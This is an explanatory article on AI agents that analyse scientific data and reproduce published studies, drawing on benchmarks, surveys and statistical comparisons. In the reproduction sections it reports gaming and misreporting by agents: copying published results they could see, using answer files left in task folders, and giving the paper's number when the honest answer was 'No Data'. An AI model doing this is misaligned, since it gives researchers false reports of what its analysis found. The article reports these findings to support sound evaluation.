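# Language models analysing scientific data and running computational pipelines

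## What does a language model do when it analyses a dataset?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a spreadsheet or average ten thousand rows, but it can write a short program that does these things. Other software can run that program and return the output, which the model then uses to choose its next step. A model that works in this loop is called an *agent*. Scientists now use agents to process DNA sequences, fit statistical models, run simulations and repeat the computations behind published papers. Code can run without any error and still return a wrong number, and much of the research on these agents is about how often that happens and how to detect it.

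The method reached a wide public in 2023, when OpenAI released Code Interpreter, a plug-in that let its chatbot ChatGPT run Python. It came out as an alpha in March and as a beta for subscribers in July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). The code ran in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT code interpreter for better coding using only natural language* also mentions resource limits on each session. By 2024, when OpenAI had released the GPT-4o model, its *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* listed merging and cleaning large datasets among the chatbot's ordinary uses. Tests built for science followed, including a set of tasks in bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, which Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues presented in *Announcing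 BixBench* (2025).

Runs have since grown much longer. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model took an average of 192 seconds per task on GenoTEX, a gene-expression benchmark from 2024. Agents took an average of 6.8 hours on BixBench3's own tasks, each the size of a whole published study. Some of the difference is computing time, since the raw data for these tasks averages 67 GB per task.

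### The loop and the harness

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, breaks the cycle into five steps. The model first receives the user's request, along with the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools it may use and any earlier conversation. It responds with text, a request to use a tool, typically to run code or read a file, or both. Software outside the model then executes the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model receives the longer conversation and responds again. Each pass is called a *turn*, and the turns continue until the model gives an answer that requests no tool, which serves as the report.

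The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the analysis is correct. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the spending, and a run that reaches the cap may end without a final answer.

The conversation also serves as the agent's working memory. Its maximum size is called the *context window*, and when the conversation nears that limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens. For example, if a scientist writes at the start that two samples came from a faulty freezer, the model may still include them in a statistical test it writes four hours later. To guard against this, Anthropic's software lets users put lasting rules in a file, which it sends to the model with every request.

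The software around the model is called the *harness*. It gives the model files and a place to run code, and it limits time and cost. In a typical harness, used by Koch and colleagues, each agent had a machine with 32 virtual processors and five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor, a form for requesting web pages, and a command that submitted the final answer and ended the run. A second language model screened the web requests and blocked pages that could reveal the answers, such as the original paper. No run could exceed 24 hours or 5,000 messages.

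Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) define an agent in *BioAgent Bench* as a model plus its harness. They do not interpret their results as a comparison of bare models, because the harness heavily influences how well an agent does. A test score for a named model is therefore always a score for that model in a particular harness.

### One small analysis, turn by turn

In an invented example, a biologist uploads a table of RNA counts, which measure how active each gene is. The table has a row for each of 20,000 genes and a column for each of twelve mice, six of which received a drug. She asks which genes the drug affects.

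| Step | What the model's code does | What comes back to the model | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Reads the file | 20,000 rows, 12 columns, no error | Often a preview of the table |
| Inspect | Prints the first rows and the total count for each mouse | One mouse has a third of the reads of the others | Nothing, unless she opens the code |
| Filter | Drops genes with very low counts | 14,000 genes remain | Perhaps a line in the report |
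| Test | Compares the two groups gene by gene and corrects for the number of tests | 212 genes pass the threshold | The number, sometimes a table |
| Plot | Draws a chart of the differences | An image file | The chart |
| Report | Nothing: the model writes text and requests no tool | Nothing | All of it |

According to *ChatGPT*, the University of Maine System's guide to the tool's data analysis, ChatGPT starts by reading the first several rows of an uploaded file to identify the column names and data types. It will miss an error in row 9,000, such as a gene name that spreadsheet software has turned into a date, unless later code checks for it.

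The model must decide whether to keep the unusual mouse and where to set the cut-off for weakly active genes. These decisions require judgement and can change the list of 212 genes, but they are also the steps the biologist is least likely to see. How much a user can follow depends on the product. Anthropic lets developers show only the final result, each tool request as it happens, or a live stream of the model's text. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises users to review the generated code, its outputs and its assumptions before relying on a result.

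An agent that repairs software works in much the same loop, but Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that the similarity is misleading. A programming agent can run the program's tests, and each failure rules out a wrong version. In the mouse study, no test fails when the cut-off is a bad one. Only new measurements could settle whether a gene really responds to the drug. The agent can't make them, and further rounds of analysis mostly produce more plausible results. The contrast is perhaps a little overstated, since an analyst can add a known effect to simulated data and check that the code finds it. But this checks the code and doesn't establish whether twelve mice support the conclusion.

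### Reading the numbers in the report

Suppose the report lists one gene as 1.8 times as active in the treated mice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.5 and p = 0.003. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect and the assumptions of the test held, not the probability that the drug has no effect. Even if the drug did nothing, about 700 of the 14,000 genes (5%) would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the testing step includes a correction for this.

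A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the experiment. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the analysis aims to estimate, here the ratio of average gene activity with and without the drug in mice of this strain. If a line of code leaves out the females, the p-value and the interval can both be correct, but for a different estimand, the ratio in males.

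A result from Fa and Culjak shows why all of these need to be read together. They told an agent to find evidence in US health-survey data that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. The agent reported that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023 and p = 0.0006. Under that statistical model, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, so the difference is tiny. The estimand is also an association among people in a survey, so the figures don't directly show what would happen to someone who took vitamin D.

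### Kinds of tool

ChatGPT's data analysis is a *chat tool with a code sandbox*. The user uploads a file and asks questions, and ChatGPT runs Python in an environment that keeps variables from one piece of code to the next. According to OpenAI, this environment cannot make web requests, so the user has to supply or connect any outside data. A *notebook agent*, such as Edison Analysis from Edison Scientific, writes its work into a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code, output and explanation together. The user can then rerun the notebook, preferably from the top, because cells run out of order can leave results that a fresh run does not reproduce.

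A *command-line coding agent* can do more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one that runs in the user's terminal and can issue any command the user could, including commands that run the specialist software on a scientist's computer. In manual mode, the program asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. The program saves every message, tool use and result to a text file, so someone can later check which code ran. It can undo its changes to files, but not to remote databases.

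A *workflow manager* such as Snakemake or Nextflow executes a *pipeline*, a chain of computational steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. It contains no language model. In Snakemake, which Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake*, the scientist writes rules for getting certain output files from certain input files. When someone asks for a final file, Snakemake looks for a rule that can produce it, then for rules that can produce that rule's inputs, and so on back to files that already exist. This produces a *dependency graph*, whose arrows run from inputs to outputs and never form a loop. According to *Scalable Workflows and Reproducible Data Analysis for Genomics*, Snakemake then runs only the steps whose output is missing or older than its inputs. Nextflow serves the same purpose, with processes that pass data to one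 another through channels.

Given the same files and rules, a workflow manager such as Snakemake follows the same plan every time, whereas an agent may take different steps on a second run. The two work well together because an agent can write the Snakemake rules and let Snakemake run them, and other people can then rerun the steps without the agent.

Dependency graphs also help describe what an agent has to get right. Koch and colleagues arranged the 138 *artifacts* (files that an analysis produces) in their benchmark by how many steps they are from the raw data. A matrix of gene counts is one step away, a table of genes that differ between groups is two, and a list of the biological pathways those genes belong to is three. An error in the count matrix can spoil everything that depends on it.

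### Reproduction, re-implementation and replication

Many tests of agents use published studies, and the words for repeating a study vary between fields. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. This leaves no separate term for a common case in work with agents, in which someone takes the original data but writes new code from the paper's description of its methods. This case is *re-implementation*, a form of *reproduction* in the wider sense of getting a study's results again from its own data, with old or new code. *Replication* tests the study's claim on new data.

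The National Academies committee expected near bitwise agreement in many cases when the same code is run on the same data. A re-implementation cannot be expected to match as closely, because a methods section rarely specifies every setting. The tasks of Koch and colleagues are re-implementations, in which the agent receives the raw data and a description of the tools, parameters and filtering rules, and has to write the analysis itself.

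### How researchers grade an agent

One way to grade is a deterministic comparison with an *answer key*, a reference result that the agent does not see. Koch and colleagues used the artifacts of the original papers as the key. For a gene-count matrix their program first measures whether the agent recovered the right genes and the right samples. The measure is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the agent's entries that occur in the published file and R the share of published entries that the agent found. It then compares the values by Lin's concordance correlation coefficient,

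CCC = 2r·sₐ·sₚ / (sₐ² + sₚ² + (mₐ − mₚ)²),

where r is the ordinary correlation between the agent's values and the published ones, and s and m are the standard deviation and mean of each set. Unlike r, this measure falls when the scale is wrong. If every untransformed count were exactly twice the published one, r would be a perfect 1 and the CCC would be below 0.8.

The program multiplies the measures, and a product of 0.80 or more is a pass. For example, a file with an F1 of 0.95 for genes, an F1 of 1.00 for samples and a CCC of 0.90 scores 0.855 and passes. If its CCC were 0.82, it would score 0.78 and fail. A missing or unreadable file scores zero. This grading is repeatable, but a scientist who chose another valid method would also fail, so the task has to prescribe the method. Any error in the original paper also becomes part of the answer key.

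The 0.80 threshold comes from a second way of grading, in which people apply a *rubric*, a set of criteria fixed in advance. Experts rated 25 of the agents' artifacts from 1 to 5 for how well each preserved the biological meaning of the original, with a 4 meaning that the discrepancies did not change the main interpretation. Koch and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.80 because that was the average score of the artifacts rated 4 or 5. This pass mark is thinly supported. It is also strict, because unless all the acceptable artifacts scored the same, some of them scored below the average and so fail.

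Expert review is slow, and Fa and colleagues considered it impractical for the number of runs they had. They used an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades the agent's work. They chose it mainly because many bioinformatics problems have several valid solutions with different numbers of steps, which are hard to grade with a fixed answer key. The judge received the expected result, the agent's result and a list of the agent's output files, and estimated how many of the required steps the agent had completed. Its instructions put evidence of completion ahead of numerical accuracy, so a high completion rate on this benchmark means that the agent completed most of the pipeline, but its final numbers may still be wrong.

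Benchmarks also differ in which part of the work they grade. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* contrasts BLADE, which checks whether a model takes similar steps to a human scientist, with BixBench, which checks whether it reaches similar conclusions. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. To find out why runs fail, Koch and colleagues added an LLM judge that read a shortened record of each run and attached labels from a list of ten kinds of failure. *OmicsBench (2026)* objects that fixed lists like this miss any kind of failure the designers did not foresee.

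## What do working scientists use these tools for?

In everyday research, scientists mostly use AI to write code, and far fewer use an agent that carries out an analysis by itself. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research, almost all of them in the United States (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). Of the 609 who named a main AI tool, 64% chose ChatGPT. Only 17 named Claude Code or Cursor, which work largely as agents. It is unclear how many of the ChatGPT users had it run code as well as write it. The respondents came from mailing lists and online groups, and graduate students were the largest category, so these shares may not hold for scientists in general.

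Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a command-line coding agent more than once a week (39% of economists and 6% of public health researchers). The most common use was writing code to analyse data, reported by 97% of the agent users and 77% of the other AI users. Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered accounts on its own product, and expects they use AI more than non-respondents do.

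A smaller survey shows a similar gap between chatbot and coding tool use. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 84% of 322 members of an American public policy association had used a general AI assistant in the past year, but only 29% had used AI coding tools.

Larger surveys give little detail about data analysis. Springer Nature's survey received 10,480 responses in March 2026. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly half of respondents often use AI to gather information and edit text, but gives no figure for analysis. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that 62% of more than 2,400 researchers surveyed used AI for "research and publication tasks", a category that could include both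 statistics and proofreading. Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) has the best sample, with 6,215 researchers who broadly represent two large German research organisations. Writing code was among their most common uses of AI, but the data are also the oldest, collected in June 2024.

AI companies can measure use by counting messages instead of surveying people. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT receives 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. OpenAI counts a message as advanced if it is research-oriented and would take graduate-level expertise to answer. These users send coding messages nearly 12 times as often as typical users do.

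According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), OpenAI's breakdown shows that scientists and engineers use ChatGPT most for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's survey, which asked whether people used AI for a task at all. A scientist who uses it to edit text every day and to analyse data once a month would count as using it for both. OpenAI also lists coding separately from data analysis, so a request for a plotting script may count as coding.

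### The common jobs

The most detailed evidence on particular tasks comes from the 2025 survey of scientists who program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) sorts 506 written accounts of respondents' recent tasks into categories. Some accounts fall into more than one.

| Job | Share of accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handling data | 23.9% | Joining two tables from separate files |
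| Plotting | 19.8% | Giving each bar in a chart its own colour |
| Debugging | 17.4% | Finding out why a regression returned an error |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 11.7% | Solving a system of nonlinear equations |
| Statistical analysis | 10.9% | Exploring a table of gene activity |
| Systems and hardware | 9.7% | Reading and writing a binary file |
| Translating between languages | 4.7% | Turning a Python script into MATLAB |
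| Understanding someone else's code | 4.5% | Reading the code behind a published paper |

The shares show which tasks people chose to describe, not how much time they spend on each.

In the data-handling accounts, respondents often knew which operation they wanted but not how to write it in a particular software library. They asked for help with merging tables, filling in missing values and combining recordings from instruments with different sampling rates. One respondent could have written a step in SAS, a commercial statistics package, but nobody else in the group used it, so the respondent asked an AI tool for help with R. O'Brien and colleagues sorted accounts by their main purpose and discuss this one under data handling, so the 4.7% figure probably understates how common translation between programming languages is. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians* also tests GPT-4o on translation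 between several statistical languages.

Many plotting requests were for small changes, such as thicker lines or different labels. In 56 of the 100 plotting accounts, the respondent checked the result by looking at the graph. That is enough to check line thickness, but a graph can look right when half the data is missing.

In a typical debugging account, the respondent pasted an error message into the chat and asked for an explanation or a fix. The cause was often an unfamiliar programming language or a new software version. One respondent's script worked in MATLAB 2022 but failed in MATLAB 2025. In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, the only check was running the code again, which can show that the error is gone but not that the results are correct.

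Many of the people who wanted help with statistics had already chosen a method and needed the right function for it. One had planned a set of models in the statistics package SPSS and wanted to run them in R. Others asked the chatbot to recommend a method. One asked which analysis in R would help find "significant insights" into the connection between some variables, which left both the question and the method to the chatbot.

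Across all the accounts, 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Respondents' self-rated confidence in judging the AI's output had no reliable link to the checks they reported. The accounts can't show how often the accepted code was wrong, because nobody reran it.

### Chat tools compared with statistics packages

Several studies have tested chat tools by comparing their results with those of a standard statistics package on the same data. Sebo and Wang (2026), in *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, used two example datasets that come with the package Stata, one on 74 cars and one on the climate of 956 American cities. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for counts, means, standard deviations, medians, quartiles and similar figures. The test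 covered 104 items, each checked in six sessions, and each model matched Stata on 576 of the 624 checks, or 92.3%. The same eight items failed every time.

All eight were pairs of quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. There are several accepted ways to calculate a quartile. To find the lower quartile of the 74 car prices, Stata multiplies 74 by 0.25, gets 18.5, rounds up to 19 and takes the 19th lowest price, 4,195. The chatbots used position 1 + (74 − 1) × 0.25 = 19.25, a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th, which gives 4,220.25. When Sebo and Wang specified Stata's rule, both chatbots reproduced Stata's numbers.

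This is good evidence that current chat tools can summarise a small, clean table. But the prompts listed every statistic and specified which columns were categorical, and Sebo and Wang could not tell whether the models had run code.

In *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5*, Strale, German and colleagues (2026) moved on to 13 harder procedures, including rank-based tests, logistic regression and survival analysis. They compared the two programs on data from published studies, dissertations and university teaching. Most results were identical. Some test statistics and the estimates of one survival model differed slightly, but this didn't change which results were statistically significant. Strale and colleagues attribute the differences to details such as how each program handles tied values and when it stops refining an estimate.

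Again, each prompt named the test and the variables, so GPT-5.5 did not have to choose a method. The 13 procedures also leave out those on which earlier comparisons found the largest disagreements. *Confirming SPSS Results With ChatGPT-4 and o3-mini Models* (Strale, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 analyses. According to the newer paper, the models agreed well with SPSS on simple statistics but differed on factorial ANOVA and MANOVA, which compare groups on several factors or several outcomes at once. A follow-up study also found larger differences on these two methods and on repeated-measures ANOVA.

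Tests of GPT-4, now of historical interest, showed a similar pattern. *A Comparative Evaluation of Statistical Product and Service Solutions (SPSS) and ChatGPT-4* (Shahrul and Syed Mohamed, 2024) reports identical results from SPSS and ChatGPT-4 for t-tests, which compare two averages, and for simple linear regression. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4.0's data analytic proficiency in epidemiological studies*, two evaluators rated the model's descriptive statistics "highly consistent" with those of standard packages but its correlational analyses only "consistent". *ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics* reports that accuracy was low with basic prompts and that answers varied between trials. It attributes the errors to how the model followed instructions and read intermediate outputs, not to the Python code that did the calculations.

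*Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* compares ChatGPT with statisticians on a harder task and shows a more worrying kind of disagreement. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as scores of hip function, ChatGPT's estimates differed from the statisticians' by a median of 8.62%, but some errors were much larger. For three different scores, the statisticians' estimates were 81.14, 87.94 and 78.59, and ChatGPT's estimate was 6.33 each time. A choice between valid definitions is unlikely to explain these differences. The repeated number would have been the one obvious sign of a problem to someone who saw only ChatGPT's results.

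Most of these comparisons start with a finished table and a named method, but data handling is the most common job in the survey of scientists who program. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear which stages of a clinical analysis agents perform reliably and which need expert oversight.

### Practical limits

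A chat tool with a code sandbox runs on the vendor's computers, which have fixed amounts of storage and memory. A spreadsheet from a small experiment will usually fit, but the raw data for a genomics study often will not. A scientist whose files are too large can ask the chatbot for code and run it on a university computer, or use a command-line agent there.

Without internet access, the model also cannot download a specialist package that the vendor has not installed. It may use a different package instead, and the two may have different default settings. The quartiles in Sebo and Wang's test show how such a difference can change a number without causing an error.

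Sessions can also lose their *state*, the tables and variables that the code has created in memory. If the sandbox closes, these disappear but the conversation remains. The model may then refer to a cleaned table that no longer exists, and someone has to reload the file and rerun the earlier steps, which is easy with a saved script. There is little published evidence on how often file sizes, missing packages or lost sessions interrupt real work.

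In the public policy survey, at least 60% of respondents cited data privacy as a barrier to using AI more, and nearly four in ten worked at institutions with no formal AI policy. The German researchers mentioned legal uncertainty more often than any other barrier. Uploading a file to a chat tool sends it to another organisation, which the consent forms or contracts covering patient data may not allow.

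Running an agent on one's own computer does not necessarily keep data private, because the harness sends the output of each step to the model. If the agent prints the first ten rows of a patient table and the model runs on a vendor's servers, those rows leave the computer. It is safer to give the model only the column names and some invented rows, then run its code privately on the real data. Some universities provide their own AI tools, but according to Springer Nature only 11% of researchers have institutional funding for their main AI tool. Most use free tools or pay for them personally, so their institution may never have checked how the vendor handles data.

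Finally, two sessions may give different answers. Sebo and Wang got identical numbers from every repeat, probably because their prompts left the model so few choices. Answers to open questions can vary more. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code in two separate sessions for interesting patterns in the same dataset and got different findings. The model itself may also change between sessions. In their GPT-5.5 comparison, Strale and colleagues could record only the subscription, the model's name and the dates of use, because ChatGPT's interface shows no build number.

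### What a notebook agent hands back

Some products return the whole analysis as a file that the user can edit. *Performance of our Platform Agents* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Edison Analysis as the public version of Finch, an agent previously available only in a closed test. Edison Analysis takes datasets and a question, and can fetch more data from public scientific databases. It then writes and runs code in Python, R or Bash. According to Edison Scientific, the user gets a written report with at least one figure, and can download the Jupyter notebook with its data.

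The difference matters most when the user wants to change something. Suppose the biologist with the twelve mice gets a chat answer listing 212 genes and wants to try a different cut-off for weakly active genes. She can ask again, but the model may change other steps when it rewrites the code. In a notebook, she can edit one line, rerun the cells from the top and compare the two lists. She can also send the notebook to a colleague, who can do the same without using the agent. To get matching results, they may need the same package versions as in Edison's environment.

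A chat tool that shows its code offers some of this, but the user may have to piece it together from several turns. Edison Scientific's claim that its notebooks make the agent's reasoning "fully auditable" is too strong. The cells show which rows the agent removed and which test it ran, but a reader still has to judge whether those were good choices. This judgement is needed because the agent's accuracy on BixBench was 46% in the company's own test at launch.

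In one of Edison Scientific's demonstrations, the agent analysed gene activity in tumours and detected that differences in tissue preservation were affecting the measurements. The company reports that the agent corrected for these differences appropriately. A biologist can use the notebook to find the lines of code that made the correction, remove them and see how much the results depend on the correction.

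## Can agents reproduce a published analysis?

Reproducing a study can mean running its original code on its original data, repairing that code if it no longer works, or re-implementing the analysis from the paper's text. Each task is harder than the one before. The best agents now get over 90% of individual results right when they run code that people have already confirmed to work. When they re-implement an analysis, they usually recover the direction of each effect but closely match fewer than half of the published estimates.

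### Running the authors' code

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for running authors' code. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. In 2024 the best agent used GPT-4o and scored 19% at this level, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed only 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5, both running in CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark.

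Agents' scores are now close to the maximum. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of agents' runs and found 15 errors in the hardest tasks, including wrong values in the answer key. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. The top agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected set, and the next four each solved 38. On 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100%.

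Part of this progress came from better harnesses. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5, which scored 26.7% in 2025, reached 84.6% in Codex, although the task corrections probably account for some of that increase.

The most common cause of failure was a wrong metric or calculation, which accounted for 18 of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified. The agents' confidence did not help find such errors. Five Codex agents succeeded on 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and they were no more confident when they were right than when wrong.

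In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people who worked with an agent finished a reproduction in less than half the time taken by people working alone. The true saving may be larger, because a fifth of those working alone had not finished by the three-hour limit.

An important limitation of CORE-Bench is that its papers come from CodeOcean, a platform where authors deposit their code together with a working software environment. Most authors share their files in less orderly ways. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore built SocSci-Repro-Bench from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with files spread across five online repositories.

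The researchers wanted to measure the agents, not the quality of the papers' materials, so they ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept a result only if it matched the published one every time. For example, they dropped a question about vaccine misinformation because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38, so an agent could have done everything right and still received no credit.

The screening left 221 tasks. Most require a number from a table or a feature of a plot, and 29 require only a yes or no. The correct response to ten of the tasks is "No Data" because the authors could not share their data. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files. The agents had no web access, but their instructions specified which scripts to run.

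| Average of three runs | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks where the agent could not get the code to work | 0% | 17.8% |
| "No Data" tasks answered correctly | 100% | 100% |
| "No Data" tasks answered correctly with the paper supplied | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The scores for whole papers are lower because each paper has about four tasks, and one wrong answer fails the paper. This row is the relevant one for judging whether an agent can reproduce a whole study.

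Codex often failed because an R package was missing or because a script contained a file path that existed only on the author's computer. When it produced an answer, it was right only 75.5% of the time. However, the same model in the same harness solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, so the gap between the two agents may partly reflect the restricted environment in which Alizadeh and colleagues ran them. Codex's score also depended on the prompt, rising from 47.2% with the one written for Claude Code to 62.1% after the researchers added advice on fixing common problems.

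Giving the agents the original paper raised overall accuracy slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex, but made them worse at recognising when a reproduction was impossible. In 11 of 30 attempts at the "No Data" tasks, Claude Code no longer gave the correct response. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead, and that a prompt encouraging agreement with the paper also led to such errors. An agent checking a study should therefore not see the published results until it has produced its own.

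### Repairing code that no longer runs

Shared code often fails on another computer. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, cite an earlier study in which about 74% of shared R scripts did not run in a clean software environment. To test whether language models can fix such code, they put errors into copies of the scripts from five R studies that reproduced fully, creating 130 broken versions with a known correct output. A repair counted only if the script ran and its output matched the original.

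The study compared two workflows. In the *prompt-based* workflow, the model received the broken script and the error message and returned a new script. A program then ran it and sent back any new error, for up to five rounds. In the *agent-based* workflow, the model worked as an agent inside the project folder for up to 20 minutes. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-Coder. The prompt-based figures are for the fullest prompt, which included the paper's text and all the supporting scripts.

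| Errors in the script | Prompt-based | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate, such as a missing variable | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as a missing function | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The advantage was largest for simple errors. An agent can fix a wrong file path by listing the files in the folder, whereas a model given only the script has to guess the path. Some of the advantage may also come from extra attempts, since 20 minutes can allow more than five rounds.

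For models without tools, more information helped most when part of the analysis was missing. GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of these structural cases when given only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when given the fullest prompt.

These rates may not carry over to real repositories. All 130 cases come from five studies, and the researchers chose the errors. The folder also contained the text of the paper, so an agent could have rewritten a missing step until its output agreed with the published result. Shah and colleagues also stored the correct outputs in the same environment. They inspected the agents' logs and found that no agent had read these outputs before finishing a repair, but the set-up did not prevent them from doing so.

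### Re-implementing the analysis from the text

Without the authors' code, an agent has to make every decision that the paper leaves out. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues) tested agents this way on 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of published studies, had already rated all 48 as fully reproducible.

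The researchers had a language model extract a description of each paper's methods and copy the layout of its results tables without the numbers. The agent received only this description, the empty tables and the data, because in early trials agents that could see the results often copied them. It then wrote a Python script to fill in each table. The researchers also searched the agents' code for hard-coded numbers. None of the original analyses was mainly in Python, so an agent could not simply repeat code it had seen in training.

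Kohler and colleagues tested seven agents, each combining a model with a harness, and compared their *regression coefficients* (the estimated effects in the tables) with the originals. For the three best agents, the coefficient had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, these rates were 91% and over 80%. The rates exclude coefficients that the agent failed to produce, which were 18% of the total on average.

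The two measures differ because the sign shows only the direction of an effect, while the interval also accounts for its size. If a paper reports that a training programme raised weekly earnings by $50, with a standard error of $10, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about $30 to $70. An agent's estimate of $90 would have the right sign but fall outside the interval. If the published effect is instead $2 with a standard error of $5, the interval runs from about −$8 to $12, so an estimate of −$3 would fall inside it despite having the wrong sign.

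Both measures are lenient. Since 68% of the published coefficients were positive, an agent that always guessed "positive" would get 68% of the signs right. The confidence interval describes how much an estimate might vary between samples, but the agent uses the same sample as the published analysis, so a correct re-implementation should give almost exactly the published number. The results are much weaker by this stricter standard. The best agent came within 2% of the published value for 43% of coefficients, and the worst for 21%.

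Results also varied between runs. The researchers ran two of the agents three times each on 20 of the papers and graded each table from A to F. For more than 80% of tables, the grades differed by at most one step. But about half of the individual coefficients differed between pairs of runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single run can therefore show roughly how well an agent handles a table, but the individual coefficients it produces are unreliable.

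The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, also did the most work, taking 35 minutes and costing $7.54 per paper on average. With mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, the same model took 8 minutes and cost $1.11, but its signs agreed only 78% of the time.

The largest group of discrepancies arose because the papers' descriptions were incomplete or did not match the authors' code. In one study, the data recorded political parties as numbers, but the paper did not specify which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code chose 100, and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200. Neither choice would have caused an error message. Some very large discrepancies came from mismatched units, such as when the paper reported dollars and the data were in cents.

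The breakdown of causes is only approximate, because Kohler and colleagues traced each discrepancy using GPT-5.4, one of the models they were testing. But the party example shows that better models cannot remove all such errors, because an agent has to guess when neither the paper nor the data explains a code. BixBench3 avoids some of this guessing by prescribing methods. AUTOMAT and PRBench are benchmarks for work with physical simulations.

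### Machine-learning papers

Reproducing a machine-learning paper often requires training a model on specialised processors as well as analysing a table of data. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result to reproduce, such as 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, a tolerance, and a limit on computing time. An agent succeeded if it reached that result, within the tolerance, through an experiment it had run itself.

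Success depended heavily on what the authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). The best rate fell to 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and to 15% when there was no code.

These rates are far below the current scores on CORE-Bench, but the two tests are not directly comparable. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its designers had managed to run. RECLAIM also used a simple harness and tested only four models, none of them from the Claude, GPT or Gemini families, which the researchers left out because of their cost. Stronger agents might do considerably better on RECLAIM.

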